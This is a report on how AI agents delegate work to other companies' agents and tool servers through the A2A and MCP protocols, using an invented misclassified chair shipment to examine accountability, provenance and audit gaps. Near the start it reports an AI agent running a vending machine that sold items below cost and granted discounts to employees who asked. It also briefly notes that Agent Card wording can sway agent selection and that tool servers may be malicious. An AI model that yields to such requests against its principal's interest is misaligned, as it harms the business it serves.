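# AI agents that delegate to other companies' agents and tool servers

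## What it means for one company's AI to delegate to another's

Delegation between companies' AI agents means that an AI system run by one organization hands a piece of work to an AI system run by another. Open protocols, which are published rules for how two programs communicate, let companies do this even if they have never written software together. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. Google and several technology partners launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents could work with other agents, and the Linux Foundation now houses it as an open-source project.

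A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. By itself, it only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software treats that text as instructions, carries them out, and returns the results so that the model can propose a next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a system of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that holds the instructions, memory, login details and list of permitted actions. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that grants authority. Separating these parts helps avoid the common mistake of crediting or blaming the model for what the whole system did. A weak model may have broad login rights that a strong one lacks, and coding agents using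 the same model have performed better or worse depending on which commands the harness offered.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example of how an AI agent behaves in trade. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The machine ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. In the first trial, Anthropic had both made the model and set the task, so it was clear whom to ask why the cubes sold below cost. It is much less clear whom to ask when an agent buys from other companies' agents.

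### Calling a tool and delegating a task

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that fetches a share price or searches a stock list. A tool server is a service that offers such functions or data to AI applications, here through MCP. Each tool call has a fixed form that names an operation and supplies its arguments. Zhu and Cai point out that this makes the call fairly easy to control, since the service can check who is calling, reject arguments of the wrong type, log the request and return a structured answer.

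An agent delegates a task when it gives another agent a goal and lets it decide how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives the example of a restaurant whose agent looks up its own inventory through MCP, which is tool use. The agent then delegates by asking a supplier's agent, through A2A, to find an ingredient. The supplier's agent decides how to do this, and may take several turns, ask for more information, or suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. The agent that delegates the task is called the client agent, and the agent that accepts it, which another party runs, is called the remote agent.

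*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as assigning responsibility and authority as well as splitting a job into parts, which raises the question of who must account for the outcome. A program that calls a subroutine to add two numbers needs none of this. How much it matters depends on the task. A delegator can easily check a mathematical proof or throw away a bad draft of an email, but it is hard to reverse a payment or recall a lorry already on the road.

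The line between calling a tool and delegating to an agent is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the boundary lies in the interaction, not in the code behind the address, and that one system may offer both. For example, a function that returns a currency rate reads a number from a table, while one that returns a chair's customs classification may require judgement, perhaps from a model of its own. In both cases the caller receives a short string of digits.

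### An invented shipment

Later sections also use the following invented example. A retailer has 400 chairs in a warehouse at the port of Gdańsk. They came by sea from outside the European Union and have not yet cleared customs, so somebody must declare them under a customs code, the number that classifies goods for duty. A buyer at the retailer tells the company's purchasing assistant to move the chairs to Lyon for at most €6,000.

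The assistant is an agent that the retailer runs on an AI lab's model. It finds a freight broker's agent and sends it the job. The broker's agent accepts, books the transport and gets a customs code from a tool server owned by a fourth company, which sells trade data. The code is wrong, so customs officers hold the shipment. By the time the chairs reach Lyon, the retailer has lost €18,000 in storage charges and cancelled orders, three times its budget for the whole job. Nobody broke into any of the systems, and every program returned a well-formed response.

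Several roles are involved, and one company can hold more than one of them. The model developer trains a model and sells access to it. An operator runs an agent or a tool server, writes its instructions, sets its permissions and chooses which outside services it may reach. The user is the person who gives the instruction. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case the retailer and not the buyer who gave the instruction.

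| Party | Role | What it contributed | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | User | One sentence and a price limit | Everything after the request |
| Retailer | Principal; operator of the client agent | The assistant's instructions and permissions | Where the customs code came from |
| Laboratory | Model developer | The model inside the assistant | The inner workings of the broker's agent and the tool server |
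| Broker | Operator of the remote agent | The booking, and the choice of data source | How the data company arrived at the code |
| Data company | Operator of the tool server | The code | The retailer, the price limit and the deadline |

The broker's agent also runs on a model, which may come from the same laboratory as the retailer's or from a competitor. The retailer cannot tell which, because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, A2A does not show the client the remote agent's model, tools, memory or plan. If the broker's agent had passed the job to a haulier's agent, that would have been a second hand-over, or hop, and the two hops would have formed a delegation chain.

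The system that moved the chairs was a composition, meaning that it combined models, agents and tools that different organizations build and run. Any composition raises the questions of who designed the whole rather than a part, who can see the whole while it runs or afterwards from the records, and who answers for it when it does harm.

In the invented case, each company may have designed its own part with some care, but no one decided that this model, this broker and this data source should work together on these chairs. No one has a complete record either. The retailer has the assistant's log, the broker has its agent's log, and the data company may have a line in a server file.

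Accountability has many definitions. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organizations that found 113 different conceptions of the term. They find a common core in which one party owes an account to another, who has the right to ask for it. The first party reports what it did, the two argue over the report, and the second passes judgement, which may bring a sanction or a duty to compensate. In the chairs example, the retailer has the right to ask the broker for an account because the two have dealt with each other, but it has had no dealings with the data company. The broker can only report what it can see, and it can't see past the tool server. Whether a court would nevertheless make one of them pay is a question of liability, which is covered later.

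### What differs from a subcontract, and from ordinary software

Most of this is not new. A retailer that phoned a broker, who then phoned a customs consultant, could lose the same €18,000 to the same wrong code. Economists have long studied the principal–agent problem, in which the party doing the work has aims or information that the party who ordered it does not share. Tomašev and colleagues apply the problem to AI, but argue that most present agents have no hidden agenda, though a badly specified goal can lead to much the same result. They expect this to change as agents come to act for many different people and firms whose aims the other side does not know.

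AI agents can lower the cost of contracting with outsiders. One standard explanation of why firms exist is that outside contracting is expensive, because someone must find a partner, negotiate, and watch the work. An agent can find a partner and negotiate in seconds. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it can do a job itself, pass it to a thoroughly known sub-agent, use an outside agent with an established record, or try an unfamiliar one. As trying unfamiliar agents becomes cheaper, agents will probably delegate to them more often and for smaller jobs. The saving is smaller where mistakes are costly, because checking the work offsets some of it, and Tomašev and colleagues allow that a human contractor may then be cheaper.

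People in a subcontracting chain also stop to ask questions. A customs consultant would probably ask whether the chairs have wooden or metal frames before giving a code. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organizations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think about them. They take a current AI model's zone to be nearly everything that its safety training does not forbid. If A delegates to B and B to C, a small misunderstanding at the start can therefore reach C without anyone questioning it. This argument relies on an analogy with human organizations, which doesn't show how often such misunderstandings happen between real companies' agents.

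Ordinary software that calls another company's service is nearly the opposite of the shipping case, because somebody has designed the arrangement, even if badly. If the retailer's programmers had written a program to fetch customs codes, they would have picked the data company months in advance, read its documentation, agreed to its terms and tested the connection. The request would have the same form every time. If a customs code came back wrong, they could tell from the program text which service had supplied it and who had decided to rely on that service.

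When a model picks the partner and words the request at run time, programmers no longer make those decisions in advance. The same instruction may go to a different broker next week, in different words. The wording matters because an assistant that writes "400 chairs" and omits that the frames are steel gives the broker's agent less to work with when it looks for a code. Testing used to cover the one arrangement that existed, but now it covers only a sample of those that could arise. Zhu and Cai conclude that the protocols MCP and A2A make systems easier to connect but "do not establish trustworthy delegation", since a specification defines the messages and cannot guarantee that the party at the other end is competent.

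The difference is one of degree. A cautious retailer can give its assistant a list of three approved brokers and a form with a box for the frame material. A person then does much of the design again and can explain it. The list and form would not have helped with the data company, though, because the broker chose it.

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" well before anyone connected two AI agents. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, thought that the lone leader who must do wrong for the public good, a figure philosophers of the time often discussed, was a poor picture of a modern state, in which many officials contribute to a decision. In a later version of the argument, *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) held that having so many contributors makes it "difficult even in principle to identify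 who is morally responsible" for the result.

When many people contribute to an outcome, people usually blame either whoever sits at the top or the whole body together. Thompson rejected both responses because they distort what responsibility means, and proposed to look at each person individually. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The slogan "many hands" can therefore mislead people into thinking that nobody is responsible. Thompson meant that deciding who is responsible is hard and that people give up on it too early.

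The excuses that Thompson (2017) examines in *Designing Responsibility* fit the chairs case rather well. The broker will plead ignorance, because it took the code from a commercial supplier and had no reason to doubt it. Thompson argues that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and that people are negligent if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely, even if they could not have been expected to foresee the particular error. A freight broker that books customs work without any check on the codes would seem to be negligent by that standard. The data company might say that another supplier would have returned the same wrong code. Thompson replies that if this excuse worked for one party, it would work for each of the others in turn, and no one would be left to hold responsible.

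So blame can be assigned, but Thompson grants that all the individual faults together often fall short of the harm. The retailer failed to specify the frames, the broker did not check, and the data company had one bad entry. These are small lapses compared with a loss of €18,000.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument for machine learning. She observed that in an accident with many contributors, the most visible cause often lies far from the "locus of decision making". For the chairs, the visible cause is a wrong number on a form, but the decision that mattered may have been the broker's choice of a data source long before.

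Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels of a computer system. First, companies make software, and no single person in a company takes all the decisions. Second, separate groups write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the company. Third, finished programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, hardware can also cause failures, so investigators may not know whether the code or the machine failed. She named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as a fact of nature, they are tempted to blame the computer, and licence terms let a software firm own its product without liability for it.

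Cooper and colleagues add a level that she could not have considered. Developers now build on models that others have already trained, and those models are themselves the work of many hands, so the same problem recurs within each model. They call the tracing of such harms "an addressable technical challenge". That seems right for a model that a company downloads and keeps, because its parts stay the same while someone examines them. It is less obviously right for a combination of agents and tools that existed for one afternoon, because tracing then depends on whether three or four companies kept their logs and will hand them over.

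A recent preprint on automated decisions, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), argues that responsibility is harder to assign among agents than in human organizations, where a chain of command settles who is finally responsible. The agent that delegates the work has nominal authority but sees little of how the others reason, while the agent that does the work controls it but lacks the wider picture. The preprint also warns of what the scholar Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which a nearby human takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. In the chair example, that person would most likely be the buyer who typed the sentence.

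Thompson would dispute half of this, since he denied that the chain of command settles who is responsible, even in a government ministry. But a hierarchy does give someone the right to demand everyone's files, and the retailer has no such right over the data company.

Thompson's own remedy depends on an authority of that kind to appoint overseers. Because blaming individuals for past outcomes has limits, he proposed in 2017 to make named people responsible for an organization's design. They would watch its structure, correct defects, and take the blame if they failed to. He admits that it is hard for these overseers to be both independent and familiar with the organization, as they must be, and that his remedy for the problem of many hands adds more hands. The retailer could appoint an overseer for its assistant and the broker could appoint one for its agent, but no one can appoint an overseer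 for the route that the chairs took.

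## How Agent2Agent hands a task to another company's agent

The retailer's assistant handed the task of shipping the chairs to the freight broker's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A). The protocol sets the format of messages between agents and leaves each company free to build its agent as it likes. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after the launch, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs and which also houses MCP.

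Version 1.0 defines four main objects. The Agent Card is a public file in which an operator states its agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. A message is one turn in the exchange between the client agent and the remote agent, and can contain text, files, links to files or structured data. A task is a piece of work with an identifier and a status that the remote agent updates as it works. An artifact is an output of a task, such as a booking confirmation.

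The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* separates what software must do from what it should or may do. It recommends or allows, but does not require, much of what would help the retailer find out why customs officers held its chairs.

### Reading the broker's card

The assistant can find a card in three ways. The broker can place it at a standard address on its own website, where any program that knows the site can fetch it. A registry can collect cards from many companies. Or the retailer's programmers can give the assistant the card in advance. A shortened card for the broker's agent might look like this, with invented contents in A2A's own fields:

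| Field | Contents of the broker's card | Required in every card? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Freight Booking Agent | Yes |
| Description | Books road freight in Europe, including customs clearance | Yes |
| Provider | The brokerage's name and website | No |
| Interfaces | The agent's address, message format and A2A version | Yes |
| Capabilities | Can stream updates; can send notifications | Yes |
| Skills | "Book a shipment", with the example "Move 12 pallets from Hamburg to Milan by Friday" | Yes |
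| Input and output | Takes text and structured data; returns structured data and PDF files | Yes |
| Login | The accepted login methods | No |
| Signatures | One | No |

The provider field on a card is optional, so the retailer may not learn from the card which company runs the agent. A2A also has no field for the model the agent uses, the outside services it relies on, or who pays if a job goes wrong. The broker could include these details in the description or in linked documentation, but nothing requires it to.

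The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", meaning they describe what the agent is likely to do well. The broker writes this description of its own agent, and A2A provides no check on it. Researchers have tested whether a card's wording can sway a model's choice of agent, and this report describes their experiments later.

The broker learns almost nothing at this stage, because the card is public and client software may reuse a saved copy. The broker cannot tell how many assistants considered its agent and chose a competitor. Once a client has logged in, it can ask for an extended card if the broker offers one. This card may list more skills or the client's usage limits, and the broker may give different customers different versions.

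### What a signed card proves

The broker can sign its card so that others can detect changes to it. Its software removes the signature field, puts the rest into a standard form with the fields in alphabetical order and no extra spaces, and computes a signature with the broker's private key. The retailer's software puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a skill or an address since the broker signed.

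A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed this exact card. To know that the holder is the broker, the retailer needs a trustworthy source for the public key. The signature may include an address for downloading the key, but a forger could sign a false card with their own key and include that key's address. The retailer is safer if it keeps its own list of trusted keys or checks that the download address belongs to the broker. The specification allows clients to keep such a list but doesn't require it.

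Verifying the signature with the right key does not establish that the card's claims are true. A broker that has never cleared a shipment through customs can validly sign a card that offers customs clearance. It can also replace the model or data source behind the agent later without changing the signed card. The signature covers only the card, not the messages or artifacts that the agent sends afterwards. Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

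A registry could check some things that a signature cannot. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked at the registry in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. They found that customers could search the registry and control access, but it had no way to verify an agent's skills or record how well the agent had behaved.

### Choosing an interface and logging in

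Each interface in the card has an address, a message format and an A2A version. The broker lists its interfaces in order of preference, and the assistant must choose the first one it supports. A2A has three official formats, and an agent that offers more than one must provide the same functions through each, so the choice does not affect what the broker can do.

The version matters more because 1.0 changed the message layout, and programs written for 0.3 cannot read the new one. Each request should carry a version number, and the broker's agent must treat a request without one as 0.3. An agent can support both versions.

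The card lists the login methods that the broker accepts. The A2A Protocol specification leaves the client to obtain the credentials outside the protocol and requires the broker's server to check them on every request. So unless the broker runs an open agent or issues credentials automatically, the retailer needs an account before its assistant can send a job. The assistant can read an unfamiliar broker's card in a second, but opening an account may still involve people, terms and a credit check. This probably slows the move to unfamiliar agents that easier contracting would otherwise encourage.

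A2A leaves identity to ordinary web login, which here identifies the retailer to the broker as the customer, but not the individual buyer who typed the request. The retailer can check the certificate of the broker's server to confirm that it has reached the right website.

### Sending the job

The assistant now calls an operation named SendMessage, with a message such as "Move 400 chairs from Gdańsk to Lyon for at most €6,000". A2A has no dedicated field for a budget, a deadline or a ban on subcontracting, so the assistant has to put these in the text or in structured data whose meaning the two companies have agreed on. The broker learns the most that the retailer will pay if the message includes the price limit, but without that limit the broker's agent may book something more expensive.

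The broker's agent can answer a simple question, such as whether it handles furniture, with a message. For a job, it creates a task and returns one identifier for the task and another for the wider conversation, which A2A calls the context. By default, the assistant's SendMessage request stays open until the task ends or pauses. The assistant can ask for an immediate reply instead, which makes more sense for a job that takes days. Another passage in the specification contradicts this default by requiring SendMessage always to return at once, so two teams that follow the text could build agents that behave differently.

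If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the assistant may send the job again. Each message carries an identifier that the broker's agent can use to recognize a duplicate. The specification permits this check but does not require it, so a broker that leaves it out could book two lorries.

### What can happen to the task

A task moves through a fixed set of states, apart from one value that means the state is unknown.

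| State | Effect on the task | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Continues | The broker's agent has acknowledged the job |
| Working | Continues | It is looking for a lorry |
| Input required | Pauses | It asks what the frames are made of |
| Authorization required | Pauses | It needs permission to file the customs declaration |
| Completed | Ends | It has booked the transport and supplied the customs code |
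| Failed | Ends | An error has stopped the booking |
| Canceled | Ends | The retailer has withdrawn the job in time |
| Rejected | Ends | The agent has declined the job, at the start or later |

The remote agent sets the task's state, so "completed" means that the broker's agent considers the job finished. A2A has no step in which the retailer confirms it. In the chairs example, the task would reach this state with the wrong customs code, since the booking succeeded. Customs officers would hold the shipment some days later, but a task that has ended accepts no more messages. The assistant would have to open a new task in the same context and refer to the old one, and the broker's agent could reject the new task.

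The assistant can ask the broker's agent to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee success. A lorry may already have left, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage.

An agent can put a task in the "input required" state to ask for missing information. The broker's agent could have asked for the frame material, and the assistant could have answered with a message carrying the same task identifier. The data company might then have returned the right code. A2A makes the question possible, but the broker's agent has to notice that something is missing. The assistant then has to know the answer or ask the buyer, and its model might guess instead.

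An agent can mark a task "authorization required" when it lacks an access token for another service or seeks a person's approval before an action that would be hard to undo. The agent's status message must explain the request unless the two sides have settled the details elsewhere. The client can answer, correct or refuse the request, or hand it to a person, another agent or a service. If the client is itself working on someone else's task, it can put that task into the same state to pass the request back up the delegation chain.

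The specification recommends sending any credential directly to the agent that requested it, because passing it back through the chain may expose it to every agent along the way. Once the agent has the credential, it may resume work without telling the client, so a client that isn't following the task can miss the restart.

This state may be the retailer's best chance in the protocol to catch the error. If the broker's agent had asked for permission to file the declaration and the retailer had sent that request to its customs clerk, the clerk would have seen the code before the officers did. But the protocol doesn't require the broker's agent to ask or the retailer to involve a person, so the retailer could use software that approves every such request automatically.

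### Updates and the finished result

The assistant can follow the task by asking for its status at intervals (polling). This works everywhere, but the assistant learns of changes late. It can also keep a connection open and receive a stream of updates as they occur. For a job that takes days, a webhook is probably best. The assistant registers an address on the retailer's server, and the broker's server sends a notice there when the task changes. Streams and webhooks are available only if the card lists them.

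A webhook also gives the broker an address at the retailer and a credential for it. The retailer's server must check that each notice carries this credential and concerns a task in its records. A malicious client could also register an address inside the broker's own network and make the broker's server contact it. The specification recommends that agents refuse such addresses.

The assistant may still end up with an incomplete account of the task. The broker's server must try to deliver webhook notices at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. A client that loses its streaming connection may miss status messages. The A2A Protocol specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information, and lets the remote agent decide which ones to keep in the task's history. So the broker controls the record that the retailer can retrieve later, though the retailer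 can keep its own copy of what its assistant sent and received.

Results should arrive as artifacts, separate from the conversation. The broker's agent might return a PDF confirmation and a structured record with the booking number, carrier, price, date and customs code. The record presents the customs code the same way as the booking number, although the broker made the booking itself and copied the code from the data company. An artifact has a name, a description, contents and optional metadata, but no dedicated field for sources.

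Two companies can add such a field through an extension, an optional addition that an agent lists in its card. The specification gives the example of a made-up research agent that attaches the title, authors and access date of the report behind a claim about global temperatures. A similar extension could attach the data company's name to the customs code, if the broker's agent supplied the name and the retailer's software could read it.

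### Why agents keep their workings private

Much of this follows from a rule that A2A's designers call opaque execution. Agents cooperate using the skills they declare and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the project's introduction to its code, gives security and the protection of intellectual property as reasons. Both matter to the broker, because its list of carriers and its negotiated rates are much of what it has to sell, and its agent's memory may contain details of other customers' shipments. The broker would be unlikely to connect to a system that exposed these to every client.

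The rule also lets agents built on different frameworks work together. If agents had to expose their plans and memory, everyone would first have to agree on what a plan or a memory looks like.

The same rule hides the cause of the €18,000 loss. The retailer cannot see where the broker's agent got the customs code, what it sent to get it, or whether another source would have disagreed. An agent that compares three sources looks the same from outside as one that accepts the first answer. If the broker's agent had passed the job to a haulier's agent, the retailer's task could have stayed in the "working" state.

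The rule doesn't forbid disclosure, and the assistant can ask where the code came from while the task is open. But the broker's agent would reply with text its model wrote, and the retailer would have no independent record to check it against. Opaque execution seems sensible for getting companies to connect but poorly suited to reconstructing an accident. A protocol could keep an agent's workings private during the job and still require a sealed record for later disputes, but A2A does not do this.

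### Audit and human approval

Kang and Diponegoro examined this kind of gap in mid-2026 by comparing five protocols against six capabilities. They marked each capability as supported, partial or absent based on what the protocol's specification contains. The protocols were A2A, MCP, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (which routes messages between agents) and ERC-8004 (a draft standard that records agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain).

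For audit, Kang and Diponegoro looked for event logs that reveal tampering and allow someone to reconstruct a decision exactly, and found none in A2A. A2A's optional Traceability extension gives related requests a shared identifier, which would help the retailer and the broker match entries in their logs, but either company could still alter its own log before they compared them. They gave MCP a partial mark because its tool calls return structured responses, and ERC-8004 a partial mark because a blockchain keeps a history that is hard to rewrite. They point out that both records are by-products of technology that wasn't designed as an audit trail.

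The A2A specification supports this finding. It recommends that agents log security events and provide audit trails for sensitive operations but does not require either, so a broker that logs nothing can still comply. Even a perfect A2A log would not settle the chairs case, because the broker's agent got the code through MCP, outside the exchange the log would cover.

Their finding on human escalation is less convincing. They looked for rules that define when and how a decision goes to a human authority, and marked this absent in all five protocols. But the A2A specification lists a person's approval of a destructive action as one use of the "authorization required" state. A partial mark would have been fairer, since A2A provides an optional way to reach a human but sets no level of cost or risk at which an agent must stop and ask.

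The other four capabilities concern groups of agents that deliberate and vote, which a retailer and a broker do not need to do. A2A's total of 1 point out of 12 is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary delegation. The paper also wrongly dates A2A's donation to the Linux Foundation to 2026. More usefully, it notes that A2A's extensions could fill these gaps, though its authors knew of no proposal to do so. They guessed that extensions could narrow the gap considerably within six to twelve months.

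### How Eon used A2A

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter described Buzz, an assistant from the cloud data company Eon. Buzz answers plain-language questions using a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. A central agent picks a specialist agent for each question. About twenty specialists run inside the same service and need no protocol between them.

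Three kinds of agent had to run elsewhere. The first holds login details for live systems, which Buzz should not have. The second, the Eon agent, knows how a customer's data fits together and what its terms mean, and it changes on a different schedule from the assistant. The third is any agent that a customer has built and wants to connect. Eon built the first two, so it could have written its own connections to them. It needed a shared protocol for customers' agents because it had never seen them.

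A customer's administrator adds an agent by pasting its address and login details. Buzz fetches the agent's card and turns it into a tool that the central agent can call. The new agent can take the next question without anyone at Eon writing code, which is what Eon's engineers valued most about A2A. Buzz uses the skills and examples in the card as the tool's description, so whoever writes the card influences when the agent gets work. Eon added a switch that can keep an agent out of automatic selection while still letting users ask for it by name. Eon also checks every address it receives, to prevent outsiders from pointing its servers at machines inside its network.

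In this arrangement, the administrator decides which agents may work together by approving an address and a description for each. The operator can still change the agent behind them afterwards.

#### Who is asking

Eon found that A2A did not carry the identity of the person who asked the question. Without it, the remote agent treats every question as coming from the same service account. The right answer can depend on who is asking, because two teams at a customer may define "active customer" differently, and their members may have different rights to see the data.

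Eon worked around this by writing the user and session into the context identifier, the label that groups related tasks. The remote agent reads the user from the label, and the Eon agent then opens the data catalogue with that user's own access token. Schifter notes that this works because Eon controls both ends. Under version 1.0, clients should not invent context identifiers unless they know how the other side will handle them, and an agent that can't accept one must return an error. The broker's agent would not recognize a buyer's name that the retailer had put in the label. Even if it did, the name would be unverified, since anyone could write one.

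Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes a related problem that the company's engineers encountered. An agent can't make sense of a follow-up question without knowing what came before, so when a new agent takes over, it must receive the earlier conversation along with the question.

#### Where the answer came from

The biggest gap Eon found was provenance, the record of where a result came from. Schifter's example is the answer "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", which a colleague cannot check without knowing where the number came from. Eon therefore wrote its own extension, which lets the remote agent return a structured package called DataContext along with the text of its answer.

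Such an extension would have helped somewhat with the chairs. The broker's agent could have named the data company as the source of the code, so the retailer would have known which company to ask about, though it would still have had to trust the broker's claim. The broker and the retailer would also have needed to support the same extension, which is easy for Eon to arrange between its own agents but harder to arrange between firms that have never dealt with each other.

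Eon's own staff wrote this account, which covers only one company, and two of its three cases did not cross a company boundary. Eon was also still running version 0.3, but upgrading to 1.0 would not have closed either gap. Schifter writes that 1.0 still has no proper place to state who is asking, and the 1.0 artifact has no field for sources. Even so, she would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can add agents without waiting for Eon to change its software.

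### How much companies use it

*A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the A2A Protocol project's announcement of its move to the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that more than 150 organizations back the protocol. It says A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, and that Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their services for running agents. It also lists ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP as using A2A to connect workflows across their products.

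The number of companies backing Agent2Agent doesn't measure how many use it. A company can back a standard because it sells tools for it or doesn't want to be left out, without ever sending a task to another company's agent. The project is also promoting its own protocol, and its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or connected companies.

Other evidence does show that working support for A2A exists. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents A2A operations for developers who use its services, including the one that streams updates on a task. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents how outside clients can reach the software company's agents using version 0.3. Along with Eon's case, this suggests that version 0.3 was still common enough to matter after 1.0 appeared.

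Manuals show that a company can receive tasks, and Eon's account shows that at least one company sends them, mostly internally. Neither includes the most important figure here, how often an agent at one company hands work to an agent at another company that did not help build it.

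## What the Model Context Protocol shows and hides about a tool server

The broker's agent got the customs code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The retailer can't see that exchange, and the broker can see only a short question and a shorter answer.

Many companies build on MCP, though it is hard to count them. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced the current revision on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many companies use MCP or how many calls they make. In the same announcement, Austin Parker of the monitoring company Honeycomb reported that agents now make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries. This figure measures use, but it is self-reported and covers only one vendor.

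### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application that runs the model and connects it to tool servers. For each server, the host creates a client, which exchanges messages only with that server. The server can run on the same computer as the host or on another company's machines. In the chairs example, the broker's booking software is the host and the data company runs the server. MCP's client is a small part of the broker's software, unlike A2A's client agent, which is the retailer's assistant.

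The host controls which servers it connects to, enforces permissions and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. Therefore, only the broker's host holds both the retailer's request and the customs lookup.

The data company receives only what the broker's model puts in the call, so it can't search the rest of the request for clues about what the chairs are made of.

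### Looking up a customs code

Before the model can use a server, the client sends a tools/list request to get a list of the server's tools. Older revisions required the client and server to open a session first. The 2026 revision made MCP stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it, including the protocol version and the features the client supports.

The server replies with a list of tool definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the fields, and a definition from the data company might look like this, with invented contents:

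| Field | Contents | What the broker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name | find_customs_code | How to call the tool |
| Description | "Returns the EU customs code for a product" | What the data company claims the tool does |
| Input schema | "Product" is required, "material" is optional | What the tool accepts |
| Output schema | A text of ten digits | What shape the answer will have |
| Annotations | The tool only reads data | Nothing, unless the broker already trusts the data company |

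A schema formally describes the structure that data must have. Annotations are optional notes on how a tool behaves, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The data company may show different tools to callers with different permissions.

The host passes the tool definitions to the model, which picks a tool and proposes its arguments. The client then sends a tools/call request with the name find_customs_code and the product "chair". The server returns a result marked "complete" that contains ten digits.

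MCP reports two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the tool ran into a problem, and it includes an explanation that the model can use to try again. The wrong customs code triggers neither. The client should check the result against the output schema, but the wrong code would pass because it has ten digits, just as the correct one does.

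The data company could have made the error less likely by making "material" a required input. Servers must validate their inputs under the specification, so the server would have rejected a call without a frame material. The broker's model would then have had to find out the material or make one up.

The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them. If the broker had someone watching, that person would see a request to look up the code for a chair and have little reason to stop it.

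### What the answer does not reveal

The ten digits could have come from a table, from a language model, or from an agent that asked three other companies' agents and picked one of their answers. The broker would receive the same kind of result in each case, because there is no dedicated field in a tool definition for how the tool works, or in a result for who contributed to it.

A server should include its name and version with each result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), these are self-reported and unverified by the protocol, so software should not rely on them for security decisions. The same is true of the client's name. Apart from that name and the broker's login, the call need not reveal anything about the broker.

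As with an Agent Card, the operator can replace the program behind a tool without changing its public description. A server should notify clients that have asked for updates when its list of tools changes, but replacing a table with a model would not change the list. The broker would then have tested a program that the server no longer runs. A server can also be faulty or malicious, as two cases from 2025 described later show.

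Zhu and Cai's point that tool calls are easy to inspect therefore holds mainly for the company that receives them, since the broker can check only the form of the reply. A2A makes this kind of privacy an explicit rule called opaque execution, while in MCP it results from treating the server as a function to call.

### When a tool is in substance an agent

The difference between a tool and an agent matters to a broker that lets its model call tools freely but wants a person to approve each outside agent. If another company offers its agent as a tool, the model could call it without that approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Eon's Buzz already treats its customers' agents as tools.

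The Agentic AI Foundation places the boundary in the interaction, so anything the host calls as a tool would count as one. That works for describing messages, but it doesn't tell the broker whether somebody else's software is making decisions on its behalf. Zhu and Cai's definition of autonomy is more useful for that. They define it as sustained, goal-directed control in which a system selects and revises its actions under delegated authority. By that definition, a tool server is in effect a remote agent if whatever runs behind it pursues a goal that the caller has set and chooses its next steps based on what it finds.

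A database lookup clearly fails this test. If find_customs_code runs a fixed query, it matches "chair" to a row in a table and returns the code in that row. If the row is wrong, the data company can correct it and expect the same query to return the right code. The case is less clear if the data company used a model to fill the table last year, because the broker then relies on a model's judgement even though no model runs during the call.

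### A server that summarizes with a model

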